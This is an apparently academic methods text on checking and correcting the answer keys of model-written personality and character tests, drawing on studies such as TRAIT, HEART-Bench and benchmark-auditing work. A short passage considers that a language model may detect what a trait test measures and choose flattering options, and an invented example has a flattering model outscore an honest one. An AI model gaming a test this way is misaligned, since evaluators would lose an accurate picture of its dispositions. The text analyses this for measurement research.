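Lee and colleagues checked the key by asking two "psychological professionals" to guess, without seeing it, whether options were high or low. Their accuracy was 97.5% on a sample of 200 items, compared with 50% for random guessing. According to an appendix, the raters were graduate students of psychology and neurocognitive engineering. They were fluent but not native English speakers, and saw the text in both English and their own language.

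The raters saw each option with its situation and question. Lee and colleagues do not state how many of an item's four options the raters judged, or whether the 97.5% combines both raters' judgments. The meaning of the figure depends on these details, so the table gives two possible readings, each with a 95% interval for the true accuracy.

| What the 97.5% counts | Correct | 95% interval | Errors implied in the whole test |
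|---|---|---|---|
| Items, each either right or wrong | 195 of 200 | 94.3% to 98.9% | About 90 to 460 of 8,000 items |
| Options, four from each item | 780 of 800 | 96.2% to 98.4% | About 520 to 1,230 of 32,000 options |

The second interval is too narrow because it treats the options as independent, and errors within one item are probably correlated. Under that reading, the best estimate is 800 wrong options, which could be in as few as 200 items or as many as 800. Some disagreements may be the rater's mistake, so these figures are counts of doubtful labels, not proven errors. They can also miss unclear options, because a rater who cannot tell will still guess right half the time. If the raters recognized every clear option and guessed the rest, an error rate of 2.5% would mean that 5% of the options were unclear.

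The sample is also too small to assess each trait separately. An even split of the 200 items gives 25 per trait. If all five errors fell in one trait, a fifth of its sampled items would be wrong, and even a trait with no errors in 25 items could have a true error rate of about one in ten. Someone who wants to use only one scale, such as psychopathy, therefore needs a separate audit of it.

Asking only for the level takes the trait for granted. A rater who knows that an item is about extraversion can sort "keep the walks social" correctly without considering whether people choose it because they are extraverted. The retranslation task described earlier is harder because judges have to name the trait themselves. Nor does a choice between high and low reveal how high or how low, so the offer to listen and the remark about the friend's comfort would both pass as low agreeableness. (Lee and colleagues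 also trained a classifier that names the trait as well as the level, but it learned both from TRAIT's own labels.)

Raters who are right 97.5% of the time can also tell what the test is measuring, and a language model probably can too. If the model has learned which traits people like in an assistant, it can pick the options that display them. Lee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of this. Across eight models, they found that agreeableness and conscientiousness scores correlated above .9 with some benchmarks of general ability. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .5 to .98, and the more capable models had also had more training as assistants. Still, we would expect such a correlation if the high options were usually the better advice and more capable models recognized good advice more often. The audit could not detect whether the high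 options were better advice, because a correctly labelled option can also be obviously the best answer.

### Telling a model to act out the trait

Lee and colleagues ran a second check, which they call internal validity. They told a model that it was, for example, an assistant with high or low extraversion, gave it the test each time, and recorded whether its score moved in the expected direction. Averaged over eight models, the score moved as expected in 77.5% of cases for the Big Five and 83.3% for the dark traits. For questionnaires written for people, the figures ranged from 33% to 45%. For the earlier model-written questions by Perez and colleagues, the figures were 62.5% and 41.6%.

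A more detailed experiment assigned a personality to each of four models in three ways and included an explanation of the trait. On a scale where 100 means the model always chose options of the assigned level, GPT-4 averaged 95.2, GPT-3.5 88.3, Mistral-7B 83.8 and Llama2-7B 73.3. GPT-4 chose high options for 99.1% of the conscientiousness items when told to be conscientious, and for 6.1% when told not to be.

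The 99.1% result does make it unlikely that GPT-4 often swapped the high and low options of an item, because a model told to be conscientious would then have chosen options that the key scores as low. A single mislabelled option is harder to detect, since the model can usually choose a correctly labelled one instead.

However, the check cannot show that the options measure the trait. It shows that two models associate the same behaviour with the trait's name. GPT-4 was given the word "extraversion" and wrote behaviour it associates with that word. The model taking the test is given the same word and chooses the options that match it. Suppose a test maker asked one model for two responses typical of a Scorpio and two typical of a Libra, then told a second model to act like a Scorpio. The second model would choose the Scorpio options, because both models have learned from the same horoscopes.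 The test would pass the check, although star signs do not predict what people do.

GPT-4's highest score is less impressive for the same reason, because a GPT-4 model wrote the items. The printed examples suggest what its stereotypes might be. When a colleague seems withdrawn, the two responses written for a conscientious person are to schedule a formal meeting with her, or to document the observations and refer her to human resources. The responses written for someone low on the trait are to ask her casually over coffee if she's okay, or to send her a quick text. A model playing a conscientious character would probably recognize the intended pair, but plenty of conscientious people would have coffee with her. With no personality assigned, GPT-4 chose the coffee response and so lost a point for conscientiousness.

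Stereotypes may also affect how the traits relate to each other. Lee and colleagues compared correlations between traits in models assigned a personality to those that earlier research had found in people.

| Traits | People | Models with an assigned personality |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism and narcissism | .25 | .97 |
| Machiavellianism and psychopathy | .31 | .90 |
| Narcissism and psychopathy | .50 | .95 |
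| Agreeableness and Machiavellianism | −.47 | −.86 |
| Agreeableness and narcissism | −.36 | −.76 |
| Agreeableness and psychopathy | −.24 | −.65 |

Narcissism and manipulativeness were almost identical in the models, though they are only loosely related in people. It was as if instructing a model to have one dark trait gave it all three. Lee and colleagues suspect that the explicit instructions caused these high correlations. That is plausible, because comparing models told to be very high in a trait with models told to be very low will exaggerate any existing relationship. Answer options that express several dark traits at once could also have caused the high correlations.

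A weak result is also hard to interpret. When told to be highly psychopathic, GPT-4 chose high options for only 37.3% of the psychopathy items with one method of assigning the personality but 99.7% with another, although the options and key were the same. The lower figure probably reflects safety training that makes the model less likely to play the part, as Lee and colleagues also suspect, so it is weak evidence about the key.

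A better version of this check would leave out the name of the trait. The test maker could describe what a real person with a known questionnaire score has done, and ask the model to answer as that person. The score on the items would then have to match the questionnaire score, which the model that wrote the items did not supply. This would still rely on how a model represents people, and a direct test needs people to take the items. GPT-4o's responses did poorly in the *Value Portrait* project, which is a reason not to assume that the items will pass.

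### Model-written tests given to people

Lee and colleagues did not give TRAIT to human respondents, but other researchers have given people smaller model-written tests. Krumm and colleagues (2024), whose study Li and colleagues summarise, had GPT-3.5 write a test of gregariousness, a facet of extraversion, and compared it with a human-written test in 419 people. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote fewer high options than the prompt requested, and sometimes labelled an option as high although its content did not fit. The initial 11 items fitted a single-trait model poorly, and the researchers kept eight that fitted acceptably.

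The GPT-3.5 test had an internal consistency of .82 (omega, a relative of coefficient alpha) and correlated .64 with self-reported gregariousness. The human-written test had a lower consistency, .68, but a slightly higher correlation, .69. In a sample of this size, the difference between the correlations could be chance. A measure that is more consistent ought to correlate more strongly with the questionnaire, though, if both tests measure the trait equally well. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the test's consistency gives an estimate of what it would be without measurement error in the test:

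$\frac{.64}{\sqrt{.82}} = .71 \qquad \frac{.69}{\sqrt{.68}} = .84$

The model-written items seem to have more in common with each other, but less of what they share is gregariousness as people report it. This may be because the model writes similar items. Answers to eight variations on being invited to a party will agree closely, even though the items don't cover the whole facet.

Li and colleagues examined the assigned points more directly. In their first study, GPT-4 wrote seven self-consciousness items for each version of the prompt and assigned 1 or 0 points to each option. The researchers did not edit or select the results. Seven doctoral students in psychology then counted how many of the four options in each item had acceptable points. They also rated Mussel and colleagues' items in Chinese translation.

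| Items | Options with acceptable points (mean, out of 4) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, examples and formatting only | 3.49 |
| GPT-4, with a definition and detailed instructions | 3.90 |
| GPT-4, refined version of the detailed prompt | 3.90 |
| Human-written, all 21 | 3.57 |
| Human-written, the ten that suited Chinese respondents | 3.80 |

Seven judges rating seven items with four options make 196 judgments. The basic prompt drew about 25 objections and each of the detailed ones about five. The basic prompt gave examples but did not explain how to score the options, and in one item GPT-4 gave 0 points to three of them. When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, from 1.0 to 1.1, one item had three options worth a point. A few lines of code can prevent such errors by rejecting any item without two high and two low options, but they cannot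 check whether the labels suit the content.

The numbers are too small for firm comparisons. No two prompts differed significantly in scoring quality, and the same prompt at the same temperature scored 3.82 on one occasion and 3.90 ten days later. The results also don't show that GPT-4 keys items better than psychologists do, because Mussel and colleagues wrote their items for Germans, and the Chinese judges found nearly half of the translated items unsuitable. They unanimously rejected one in which a guest at a birthday party may decline to give an impromptu speech. Li and colleagues explain that in China refusing such a request often brings more social pressure than reluctantly agreeing, so someone who refuses outright may be less self-conscious than someone who gives in. A generator key can have the same fault because GPT-4, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, tends to reflect the views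 of richer countries. The prompt should therefore say where the respondents live.

The panel could see GPT-4's points while judging whether they were reasonable, which is a more lenient test than guessing the labels, as the TRAIT raters did. In the second study, another panel of seven rated 200 items that ChatGPT-5 had written with the refined prompt, covering one facet of each Big Five trait. These judges did not know that a model had written the items, but they again saw the key. Li and colleagues report that quality remained high across five rounds of generation.

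In the third study, people took the tests, and reliability and validity were satisfactory for most of the five facets, including self-consciousness. The exception was compliance, a facet of agreeableness that concerns giving way in a conflict. Scores on the compliance items did not agree well with another measure of compliance. Two panels of judges had already approved the method, so their approval did not guarantee that the scores would be valid when people took the tests.

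A weak correlation does not show which part of the test failed. The labels may be wrong, or the situations may give people reasons for their choices other than the trait. Someone may give in during an argument because they are easygoing, because they are afraid of the other person, or because the matter is trivial. Judges would rate giving in as high compliance in all three cases.

A team led by Zhang (2026), whose work Li and colleagues also describe, used several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, to write tests for all six HEXACO traits. Overall, the items were about as consistent as human-written ones and agreed about as well with other measures of the same traits. Items for extraversion and conscientiousness worked better than those for honesty-humility, emotionality, agreeableness and openness. Agreeableness caused difficulty in both projects, possibly because agreeable acts, like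 honest ones, often depend on a motive that a short option does not mention, whereas extraverted or organized behaviour is easy to see in a single action.

A whole test can show a good correlation even if one or two of its items are labeled wrongly. Li and colleagues found a correlation of .68 for the eight self-consciousness items. If those items were equally good, completely reversing the key for one of them would lower the correlation only to about .62. TRAIT lacks even this much support from human respondents.

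### Keys for characters instead of traits

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HEART-Bench*, used models to write the options but had experts set the key. The benchmark tests whether a language model can predict what a fictional character would do. It has 11 characters, each with an occupation, a Big Five profile and 1,000 invented memories. Ten have one trait set very high or very low, and the eleventh is average on all five. All face the same 64 situations, such as a teammate losing a school project moments before the presentation.

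Each option in this test is the right answer for one character and a wrong answer for the others, rather than high or low on a trait. In one item about a neighbourhood dispute, the character files the same complaint with the housing bureau in all four options. The right answer for a very introverted and fairly conscientious game developer is to have the papers ready and go alone. In another option the character gathers allies, and in the remaining two they moralize or assign blame. The total score is the share of right answers, so it measures how well a model understands the characters, not the model's own personality.

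A Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model each wrote a response for every pairing of character and situation. Three researchers with experience in personality assessment compared the responses without knowing which model had written which. In about a third of cases, all three researchers chose the same response and thought it acceptable as written, so it became the key. In the other cases, a senior professor chose, edited or rewrote a response, or dropped the pairing. Of 704 pairings, 673 were kept, and the experts changed about 15% of the words in the responses they used. A Claude model then picked three wrong answers for each question from the responses already approved for other characters.

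Peng and colleagues checked the finished questions in two ways. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed all 673 with the key in view and found no problems. It was not a neutral reviewer, because it had also written the characters' memories and one of the three candidate responses for each pairing, and had selected the wrong answers. Then three experts who had not worked on the benchmark answered 176 of the questions with the key hidden. All three chose the keyed response on 157 questions (89.2%), and two of the three did so on the other 19, although the model had found no problems with those questions either.

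The result is still strong. Individual experts chose the keyed response 96.4% of the time, and they had four options where TRAIT had two levels. The key never lost a majority vote, which suggests that it would lose one on at most about 2% of all the questions. A fourth expert reviewed the 19 disputed questions and left every key unchanged, but this review adds less evidence because the expert knew which response was keyed.

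The keys also depend on information that the tested models lack. The experts read each character's full profile, while the models normally get only an occupation and a selection of memories. Four psychology students given the same limited material agreed with the key on 80.8% of 150 questions, while the best model agreed on 64.0%. Part of any model's shortfall therefore comes from missing information or debatable keys rather than poor judgment of character.

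### Whether models do better on keys from their own family

The experts chose Gemini's response for 497 of the 673 keys, Claude's for 126 and GPT's for 50. Gemini models also got the highest scores on the finished test, possibly because they recognized responses written by their own model family.

Peng and colleagues tested this by comparing how far a family was ahead on its own keys with how far it was ahead on everyone else's. Let $F$ be the average accuracy of the family's models and $O$ that of all other models. The advantage is

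$D = (F_{\text{own}} - O_{\text{own}}) - (F_{\text{other}} - O_{\text{other}})$

where "own" means questions whose key came from that family and "other" means the rest. Subtracting the second gap allows for the possibility that the family's models are simply better at the task.

| Family | Advantage on its own keys (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.7 | −1.4 to 8.7 |
| Claude | 0.2 | −3.2 to 3.5 |
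| GPT | 0.3 | −6.7 to 7.4 |

The Gemini models were 21.7 points ahead on Gemini keys and 18.0 points ahead on the others, so most of their lead does not depend on which model wrote the key. None of the three advantages is statistically significant, but as Peng and colleagues point out, this does not prove that there is no advantage. The data are consistent with an advantage of up to 8.7 points for Gemini, enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

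Style alone does not seem to reveal the keyed answer. Without memories, the Gemini models scored 25.8% on Gemini keys and the other models 25.9%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Choosing by preference for Gemini's style would usually leave a model with several options, because 73% of the wrong answers also came from Gemini.

The comparison cannot detect a bias that affects all the questions equally. For example, the experts may have chosen Gemini's responses so often because their idea of a convincing character resembled Gemini's. If so, they would also have tended to pick whichever Claude or GPT response came closest to that idea. Gemini models would then do well on those keys too, and the calculation would count this shared preference as skill.

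One model wrote all four options of every item in the trait test TRAIT, so a general preference for that model's prose cannot favour one option over another. The model's idea of the trait could still bias the scores. A test maker can check for this by having several model families write options for the same situations and scoring every model on each set separately. If GPT models score as more conscientious than Claude models on GPT's items but less conscientious on Claude's, the ranking depends on which model wrote the items. TRAIT's published scores cannot be used to check for this because all the options came from one model.

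## Finding and correcting miskeyed options

TRAIT's raters agreed with 97.5% of the labels they checked, but a key that accurate can still give hundreds of options the wrong points. Experts also make mistakes, and GPT-3.5 made some when it labelled options for the gregariousness test. Errors with different causes have different signs. The examples in this table are invented.

| Cause | Example | What tends to reveal it |
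|---|---|---|
| Reversed label | A neighbour plays loud music. Banging on the door and shouting earns a point for agreeableness because the writer put it in the wrong slot. | Judges who label the options afresh disagree with the key |
| Option fits either level | At a party, the respondent goes out to the balcony with two friends, which could be sociable or withdrawn. | Judges split, and choices hardly depend on the trait |
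| Situation changes the act | Staying until the task is done counts as high self-discipline, but in this item the fire alarm is ringing. | Judges change their label once they read the situation |
| Desirable response taken for a high one | Listening patiently to a shy guest earns a point for extraversion because it is kind. | Judges who don't know the intended trait name another one |
| Key holds in one culture or role only | Giving orders without saying "please" counts as disagreeable, but the respondent is a surgeon in the middle of an operation. | Judges or respondents from different groups give different results |

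Many options are miskeyed before anyone reads them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong labels in seven benchmarks with about 21,000 items. These benchmarks test whether a model can pick the correct or better answer, so they measure ability rather than traits. The most common source of error was a rule that labelled a response by how it was made. One benchmark pairs a deliberately short answer with a detailed one that contains a planted mistake, and labels the short one better even when the missing detail matters more than the mistake. TRAIT uses the same kind of rule when it labels an option high or low by the slot it was written for. Other errors came from older datasets that test makers had reused without rechecking, and some items had no single defensible answer.

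### What a wrong key does to scores

Suppose every item has one high and one low option, and the key is reversed on a share $e$ of the items, chosen at random. A respondent truly picks the high option with probability $p$. On the correctly keyed items, the test records a high choice with probability $p$. On the reversed items it records one whenever the respondent picks the low option, which has probability $1-p$. The recorded rate is therefore:

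$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$

With $e = .10$, a respondent who never picks a high option scores 10 out of 100, and one who always does scores 90. True scores of 70 and 50 become 66 and 50, so a 20-point difference shrinks to 16. The test would need about 56% more items to detect the smaller difference as reliably. If $e$ is known, the formula can be rearranged to give the true score, $p = (p_{\text{obs}} - e)/(1-2e)$, but only if the errors are random.

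Random errors compress the scores without changing their expected order. Errors that cluster in one kind of item can change the order. Let $p_R$ be the share of the reversed items on which a respondent truly picked the high option. The recorded score is then:

$p_{\text{obs}} = p + e(1-2p_R)$

On a 100-item honesty scale, a key that is reversed on ten items about flattery can rank a less honest model higher. If model A makes the honest choice on 60 items, including those ten, it scores 50. If model B makes the honest choice on 55 items but flatters on all ten, it scores 65. A partial error can have the same effect. If the key gave a point to both the honest and the flattering options on those ten items, A would score 60 and B would still score 65.

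Key errors concentrated in one trait can reverse the ranking of two models when researchers average scores across traits. Suppose model A truly scores 90 on conscientiousness and 50 on extraversion, while model B scores 60 and 76. A has the higher average, 70 to 68. If the key is reversed at random on 20% of the conscientiousness items, their scores on that trait become 74 and 56, and B now has the higher average, 66 to 62. This can happen even when the overall error rate is low. In a test of eight equally long scales, an error rate of 20% on one scale and zero on the others is only 2.5% overall.

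Rankings of real models have changed in this way. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier revision of GSM8K, a school mathematics test in which about 5% of the questions were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the revision and second from the top after it. A few bad questions presumably made so much difference because strong models score close together on an easy test. Trait scores can also be close together if developers train their models towards the same polite and careful manner.

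### Blind re-keying

The cheapest check is blind re-keying, which needs no respondents. Judges who have not seen the existing key assign a new one, and the test maker compares the two keys. The procedure is the same as for an expert key, with a few changes that help to find errors.

Judges should have the choice of answering "high", "low" or "cannot tell", so that lucky guesses do not hide unclear options. They can label each option first on its own and then with its situation. If the label changes, it depends partly on the situation, and the test maker should check that the key takes this into account. The test maker should also count low options keyed as high separately from high options keyed as low, since scores shift in one direction when one kind of error is more common.

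Judges can estimate the error rate from a sample of options if they sample each trait separately. If they find no errors among $n$ randomly chosen options, the true rate is probably below $3/n$, so finding none among 60 options for a trait suggests a rate below 5%. Because a sample doesn't show which of the unchecked options are wrong, judges should check the whole scale if they find more than a couple of errors.

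Language models can make the first pass through a large test, but agreement among several models provides less evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated .56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing leading models from different companies hardly helped, because their errors were about as correlated (.42) as those of three Gemini models (.40), although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports closer similarity within a company. Adding five smaller open models to a panel of six leading ones helped more, increasing the panel's equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But the added models were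 weaker, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three models in the first comparison.

Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a panel of models against a small set of examples with trusted labels. For a trait key, that could mean about 100 options that people have labelled carefully. The test maker can see from these how often each model is wrong and which mistakes the models share, such as calling every polite option agreeable. People then label every option where the models disagree with each other or with the key, plus a random sample of the rest.

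A model's success at finding other kinds of error does not carry over to trait labels. Truong and colleagues had a model review 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 of which were invalid, and it identified the invalid ones with 98% precision. But over 90% of the invalid questions had grading faults, such as marking "$7.00" wrong when the key was "$7", and spotting these takes a different kind of judgment from deciding whether a trip to the balcony is extraverted.

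### Correlating each option with the rest of the test

Once a few hundred people have taken the test, the test maker can use their choices to check the key. For each option, the test maker correlates choosing it (1 or 0) with the respondent's score on all the other items, called the rest score. The formula is the same as for empirical keys, with the rest score in place of an outside measure. The rest score excludes the item itself because its own points would push the correlation towards agreement with the key. High options should have positive correlations and low options negative ones.

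In the invented item about the spelling mistake in a message to forty people, sending a one-line correction counts as low self-consciousness. Suppose that 50 of 200 people choose it, that they average 12 points on the other 21 items while everyone else averages 10, and that the standard deviation is 4. The correlation is $\frac{12-10}{4}\sqrt{.25 \times .75} = .22$, about three standard errors above zero, so people who send the correction are more self-conscious than the rest. This makes sense, because worrying about looking careless is a good reason to send one.

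Truong and colleagues show mathematically why the items of a sound scale should correlate positively. If each item's high option becomes more likely as a single trait increases, and nothing else connects the answers, scores on any two items will tend to rise together. A negative correlation means that one of these conditions has failed, possibly because an option is mislabeled or tied to a second trait.

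The method assumes that most of the key is right, because it checks each item against the others. Like alpha, these correlations would be the same if the whole key were reversed. A large minority of wrong labels also makes the rest score less accurate. The test maker can reduce this problem by calculating the trait score from only the items that agree well with each other, then testing the other items against that score.

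This simple statistic works well on tests of ability. Land and Bikel used answers from 114 models to rank benchmark items by how weakly success on each one correlated with success on the others. Of the 100 most suspicious items, 98% had wrong labels, as did 88% of the top 200. A more elaborate method reached 95% for the top 200. It tests whether an item's answers fit better with the assumption that very strong models always match the label or that they never do. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong after reading other models' arguments, so these figures may include mistakes that models share. The figures also exclude items on which either answer was acceptable, which are likely to be more common in a trait test.

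For each of nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues had human experts examine the 50 questions whose correlations with the other questions looked worst. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the 50 were flawed.

### Reading option curves

A correlation summarises an option in one number, which can be close to zero for several reasons. An option curve gives more detail by plotting the share of people who choose the option at each level of the trait. The simplest version divides respondents into thirds by their rest score. The table gives invented results for 600 people who answered the laughing colleagues item.

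| Option | Key | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: checks own clothes | 1 | 5% | 30% | 18% |
| B: loses the thread | 1 | 2% | 8% | 32% |
| C: carries on | 0 | 68% | 37% | 25% |
| D: asks what was unclear | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

B's curve rises and C's falls, as expected from the key. If C were worth a point in the key, its falling curve would be a strong sign of a reversed label.

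A can keep its point despite the hump in its curve, which usually marks a middling level of the trait. The shares in each column must add up to 100%, so near the top of the scale an option that expresses the trait mildly loses people to one that expresses it more strongly. The combined share for A and B rises throughout, from 7% to 38% to 50%. The hump suggests that B should earn more points than A.

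The curve for D is flat, meaning that composed and rattled speakers choose it equally often, so choosing it gives no information about self-consciousness. People may be choosing it for some other reason. Pooling two groups can also produce a flat curve. If asking what was unclear is a confident act in one country and an anxious one in another, the curve will fall in the first country and rise in the second, and the two can cancel out. Plotting each group separately would show this, given enough people in each.

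With thousands of respondents, a smooth curve can replace the thirds. At each score $x$, the estimated share choosing option $m$ is a weighted average:

$\hat{P}_m(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,Y_{im}$

Here $Y_{im}$ is 1 if respondent $i$ chose the option and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_i(x)$ add up to 1 and are largest for respondents whose scores are close to $x$. The curve will be jagged if the weights cover too narrow a range of scores and flat if they cover too wide a range.

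Guo, Zu and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Different Scoring Rules for a Noncognitive Test in Development*, used such curves to repair the expert key of a 36-item SJT about college life. For each situation, 5,564 students had picked the most likely and the least likely response. Students gained a point for picking as most likely an option that the experts had keyed as most likely, and lost a point for picking it as least likely. The scoring was reversed for options that the experts had keyed as least likely.

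The key for item 28 was clearly right. Seventy percent of students chose the keyed answer, D, as "most likely", and its curve rose with the test score. The curves had the same form when the researchers scored the test by the most popular answers, by the proportion choosing each answer, or with a statistical model that needs no key.

The experts' key for item 21 listed two options, A and C, as most likely. 95% of students picked A. Only 1% picked C, and they averaged .19 points per item on the "most likely" half of the test, compared with .46 for those who picked A. Higher-scoring students were less likely to pick C as most likely and more likely to pick it as least likely, as 79% of all students did, so the key had assigned C to the wrong question. The error had little effect on scores in the "most likely" half because few students chose C there, but in the "least likely" half it denied those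 79% a point for what was evidently the right answer.

Guo and colleagues changed the keys of a few items where both the content and the curves supported it.

| Part of the test | Alpha, original key | Alpha, revised key |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | .61 | .68 |
| Least likely | .67 | .72 |
| Both | .74 | .80 |

Raising alpha from .74 to .80 normally takes about 40% more items, or 14 extra situations, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. Before the revision, scoring by the proportion of students who chose each answer had given a higher alpha (.79) than the expert key. The revised expert key closed this gap. The researchers calculated the new alphas from the same students whose answers had exposed the errors, which inflates the result. The inflation is probably slight with a sample of this size and only a few changes.

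They also fitted a nominal response model, which estimates a separate slope for every option without being told the key. The probability of choosing option $k$ at trait level $\theta$ is:

$P_k(\theta) = \frac{\exp(a_k\theta + c_k)}{\sum_h \exp(a_h\theta + c_h)}$

The slope $a_k$ measures how strongly the option attracts people high on the trait, and $c_k$ measures how popular it is overall. The keyed option should have the largest slope. Scoring options by the rank of their slopes raised alpha to .85. But the model has two parameters per option, so it can overfit small samples, and its slopes are harder to explain to a test taker than an expert's reasons.

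A falling curve doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Land and Bikel found six suspicious items in GPQA, a science test written by experts, but presumed that the labels on those items were correct. Weak models had guessed on them, while stronger models had settled on the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore call their list of suspicious items "a review queue and not a relabeling". On a trait test, if most of the high options are also the admirable ones, the rest score partly measures the wish to look good, and an honest but unflattering option will have a falling curve even though its label is right.

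### Estimating the key and the raters together

When judges disagree during re-keying, it would help to know which of them to trust, but checking their accuracy usually requires a correct key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating observers' error rates in medical records without one. The method starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each observer's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

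With three raters, simple arithmetic can do much the same. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label 100 options as high or low. Ana and Ben agree on 86 options, Ana and Cleo on 68, and Ben and Cleo on 66. Assume that each rater is equally accurate on high and low options and that their mistakes are independent. If $a_i$ is a rater's accuracy, $q_i = 2a_i - 1$, and $g_{ij}$ is the share of options on which raters $i$ and $j$ agree, then $2g_{ij} - 1 = q_i q_j$. The three agreement rates give .72, .36 and .32, so for Ana:

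$q_{\text{Ana}} = \sqrt{\frac{.72 \times .36}{.32}} = .90$

Her accuracy is therefore 95%. The same calculation gives 90% for Ben and 70% for Cleo, although nobody has seen a correct key.

Given these accuracies, the reliability of a two-to-one vote depends on which judge disagrees. If high and low options are equally common, the majority is right about 99% of the time when Cleo alone disagrees, but only 52% of the time when Ana alone disagrees. In the second case, the option should go to another judge.

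Cultural consensus theory, from anthropology, applies the same idea to knowledge that a community shares. According to *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023), the task is like working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, describes the steps. The researcher measures how much each pair of respondents agrees, uses the main pattern in these agreements to score each respondent's competence, and averages the answers, giving more competent respondents more weight. The researcher also checks how much of the agreement this pattern explains. If it explains little, the respondents may belong to groups with different keys, and a single averaged key could be wrong for all of them.

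All these methods fail when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose Ana, who is right on 95% of options, works with two language models that are each right on 80% and always give the same answer. The models agree with Ana on 77% of options, so the formula estimates an accuracy of 100% for each model and 77% for Ana. In every hundred options, Ana disagrees with the models on 23 and is right on about 19 of those, but the models' answer is chosen every time.

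Real models are less alike than this, but the problem is still serious. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models carried about as much information as two independent judges. Their majority vote was 72% accurate on the main dataset, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Across four datasets, the Dawid-Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about them too, but Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the loss.

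*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a legal benchmark. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Agreement among the models therefore did not reliably identify the correct answer.

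### When the respondents are language models

Correlations and curves require respondents who differ, and there are few distinct language models. Land and Bikel measured how their method's precision fell as they removed models from the panel.

| Models in the panel | Wrong labels among the 100 most suspicious items |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

Truong and colleagues, who had already excluded models whose answers nearly duplicated another's, recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Many published trait studies use far fewer. With 20 independent respondents, an option with a true correlation of .20 would have a negative sample correlation almost one time in five.

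Models may also all give the same answer to an item, which leaves no variation to correlate. Land and Bikel set aside 8% of their items for this reason, many of them about safety. If every model disagrees with the key on an ability test, that is a reason to suspect the key. On a trait test, the models may instead all be low on the trait, and only blind re-keying can distinguish that from a miskeyed item.

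Researchers often get varied answers by telling a language model to respond as many different people. Yost and colleagues did this with invented police officers and fitted a nominal response model with several traits to the answers. Fitting a nominal response model can help find faulty items. But their results come mainly from a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, so they describe how one small model answers when told to be a police officer. An option that matches the model's stereotype of an officer will look good whether or not real officers behave that way.

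Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared personas with the people they were based on. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, 100 in the main comparison, and had the models answer 68 questionnaire items as those employees. The models' answers to a typical item varied about half as much as the employees' answers. Alpha was higher for the models than for the employees in 79% of comparisons, and subscales that were distinct in the employees' answers tended to merge in the models' answers. Averaging the 37 models' answers for each person matched the human data worse than any single model did.

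These results suggest that a plainly reversed label should stand out when personas answer the items, because their other answers are so consistent. A desirable option wrongly keyed as high will probably go unnoticed. For example, if listening patiently to a shy guest is miskeyed as high extraversion, and personas tend to be good or bad at everything, the personas that choose it will also choose the extraverted options, and the correlation will look right.

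In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), simulated people's answers to unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Raising the temperature or adding backstories lowered these correlations, but only because each simulated person answered more randomly. On one model, the consistency of their answers across two sittings fell to 33–59% of the human level. Useful variety has to come from stable differences between personas, which the paper tries to create by giving each one three fixed predispositions. Until someone shows that such personas respond to trait items as people do, statistics from their answers are best used to decide which options human judges should check first.

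### Correcting the key

The test maker should set the rules for corrections before seeing how corrections change the scores of the models or people being compared. Otherwise, the test maker could easily look hard for errors that lower a favoured model's score and overlook the rest.

An option should change level only if blind judges agree on the new level and the option's content explains the change. Response data, where they exist, should also support the change, as they did in the college test. Data alone are not enough, because if ten options have no relation to the trait, about five will have the wrong sign by chance. Reversing those five will raise alpha in that sample without correcting any errors in the key.

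When judges disagree about an option or its curve is flat, changing the label won't help, and the option needs rewriting. Often the test maker can fix it by stating the missing motive or detail, such as whether the speaker who questions the whisperers is calm. An option also needs new wording if it is desirable but expresses the wrong trait, or if its meaning depends on a role the item never mentions. If a key holds in only one culture, the test maker can write a separate version for the other or restrict the test to the people it suits.

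Dropping an option is simple before the test goes out but not afterwards, because nobody knows what the people who chose it would have chosen instead. It is safer to leave the whole item out of the score until people have answered a new version. If one trait loses many items this way, its scale will be shorter and less reliable, and whoever publishes the results should report this.

After the key is revised, new judges should label the changed options, and a new sample should answer the items that contain them, as in cross-validation. For a test of language models, the new sample should include models that were not used to find the errors.

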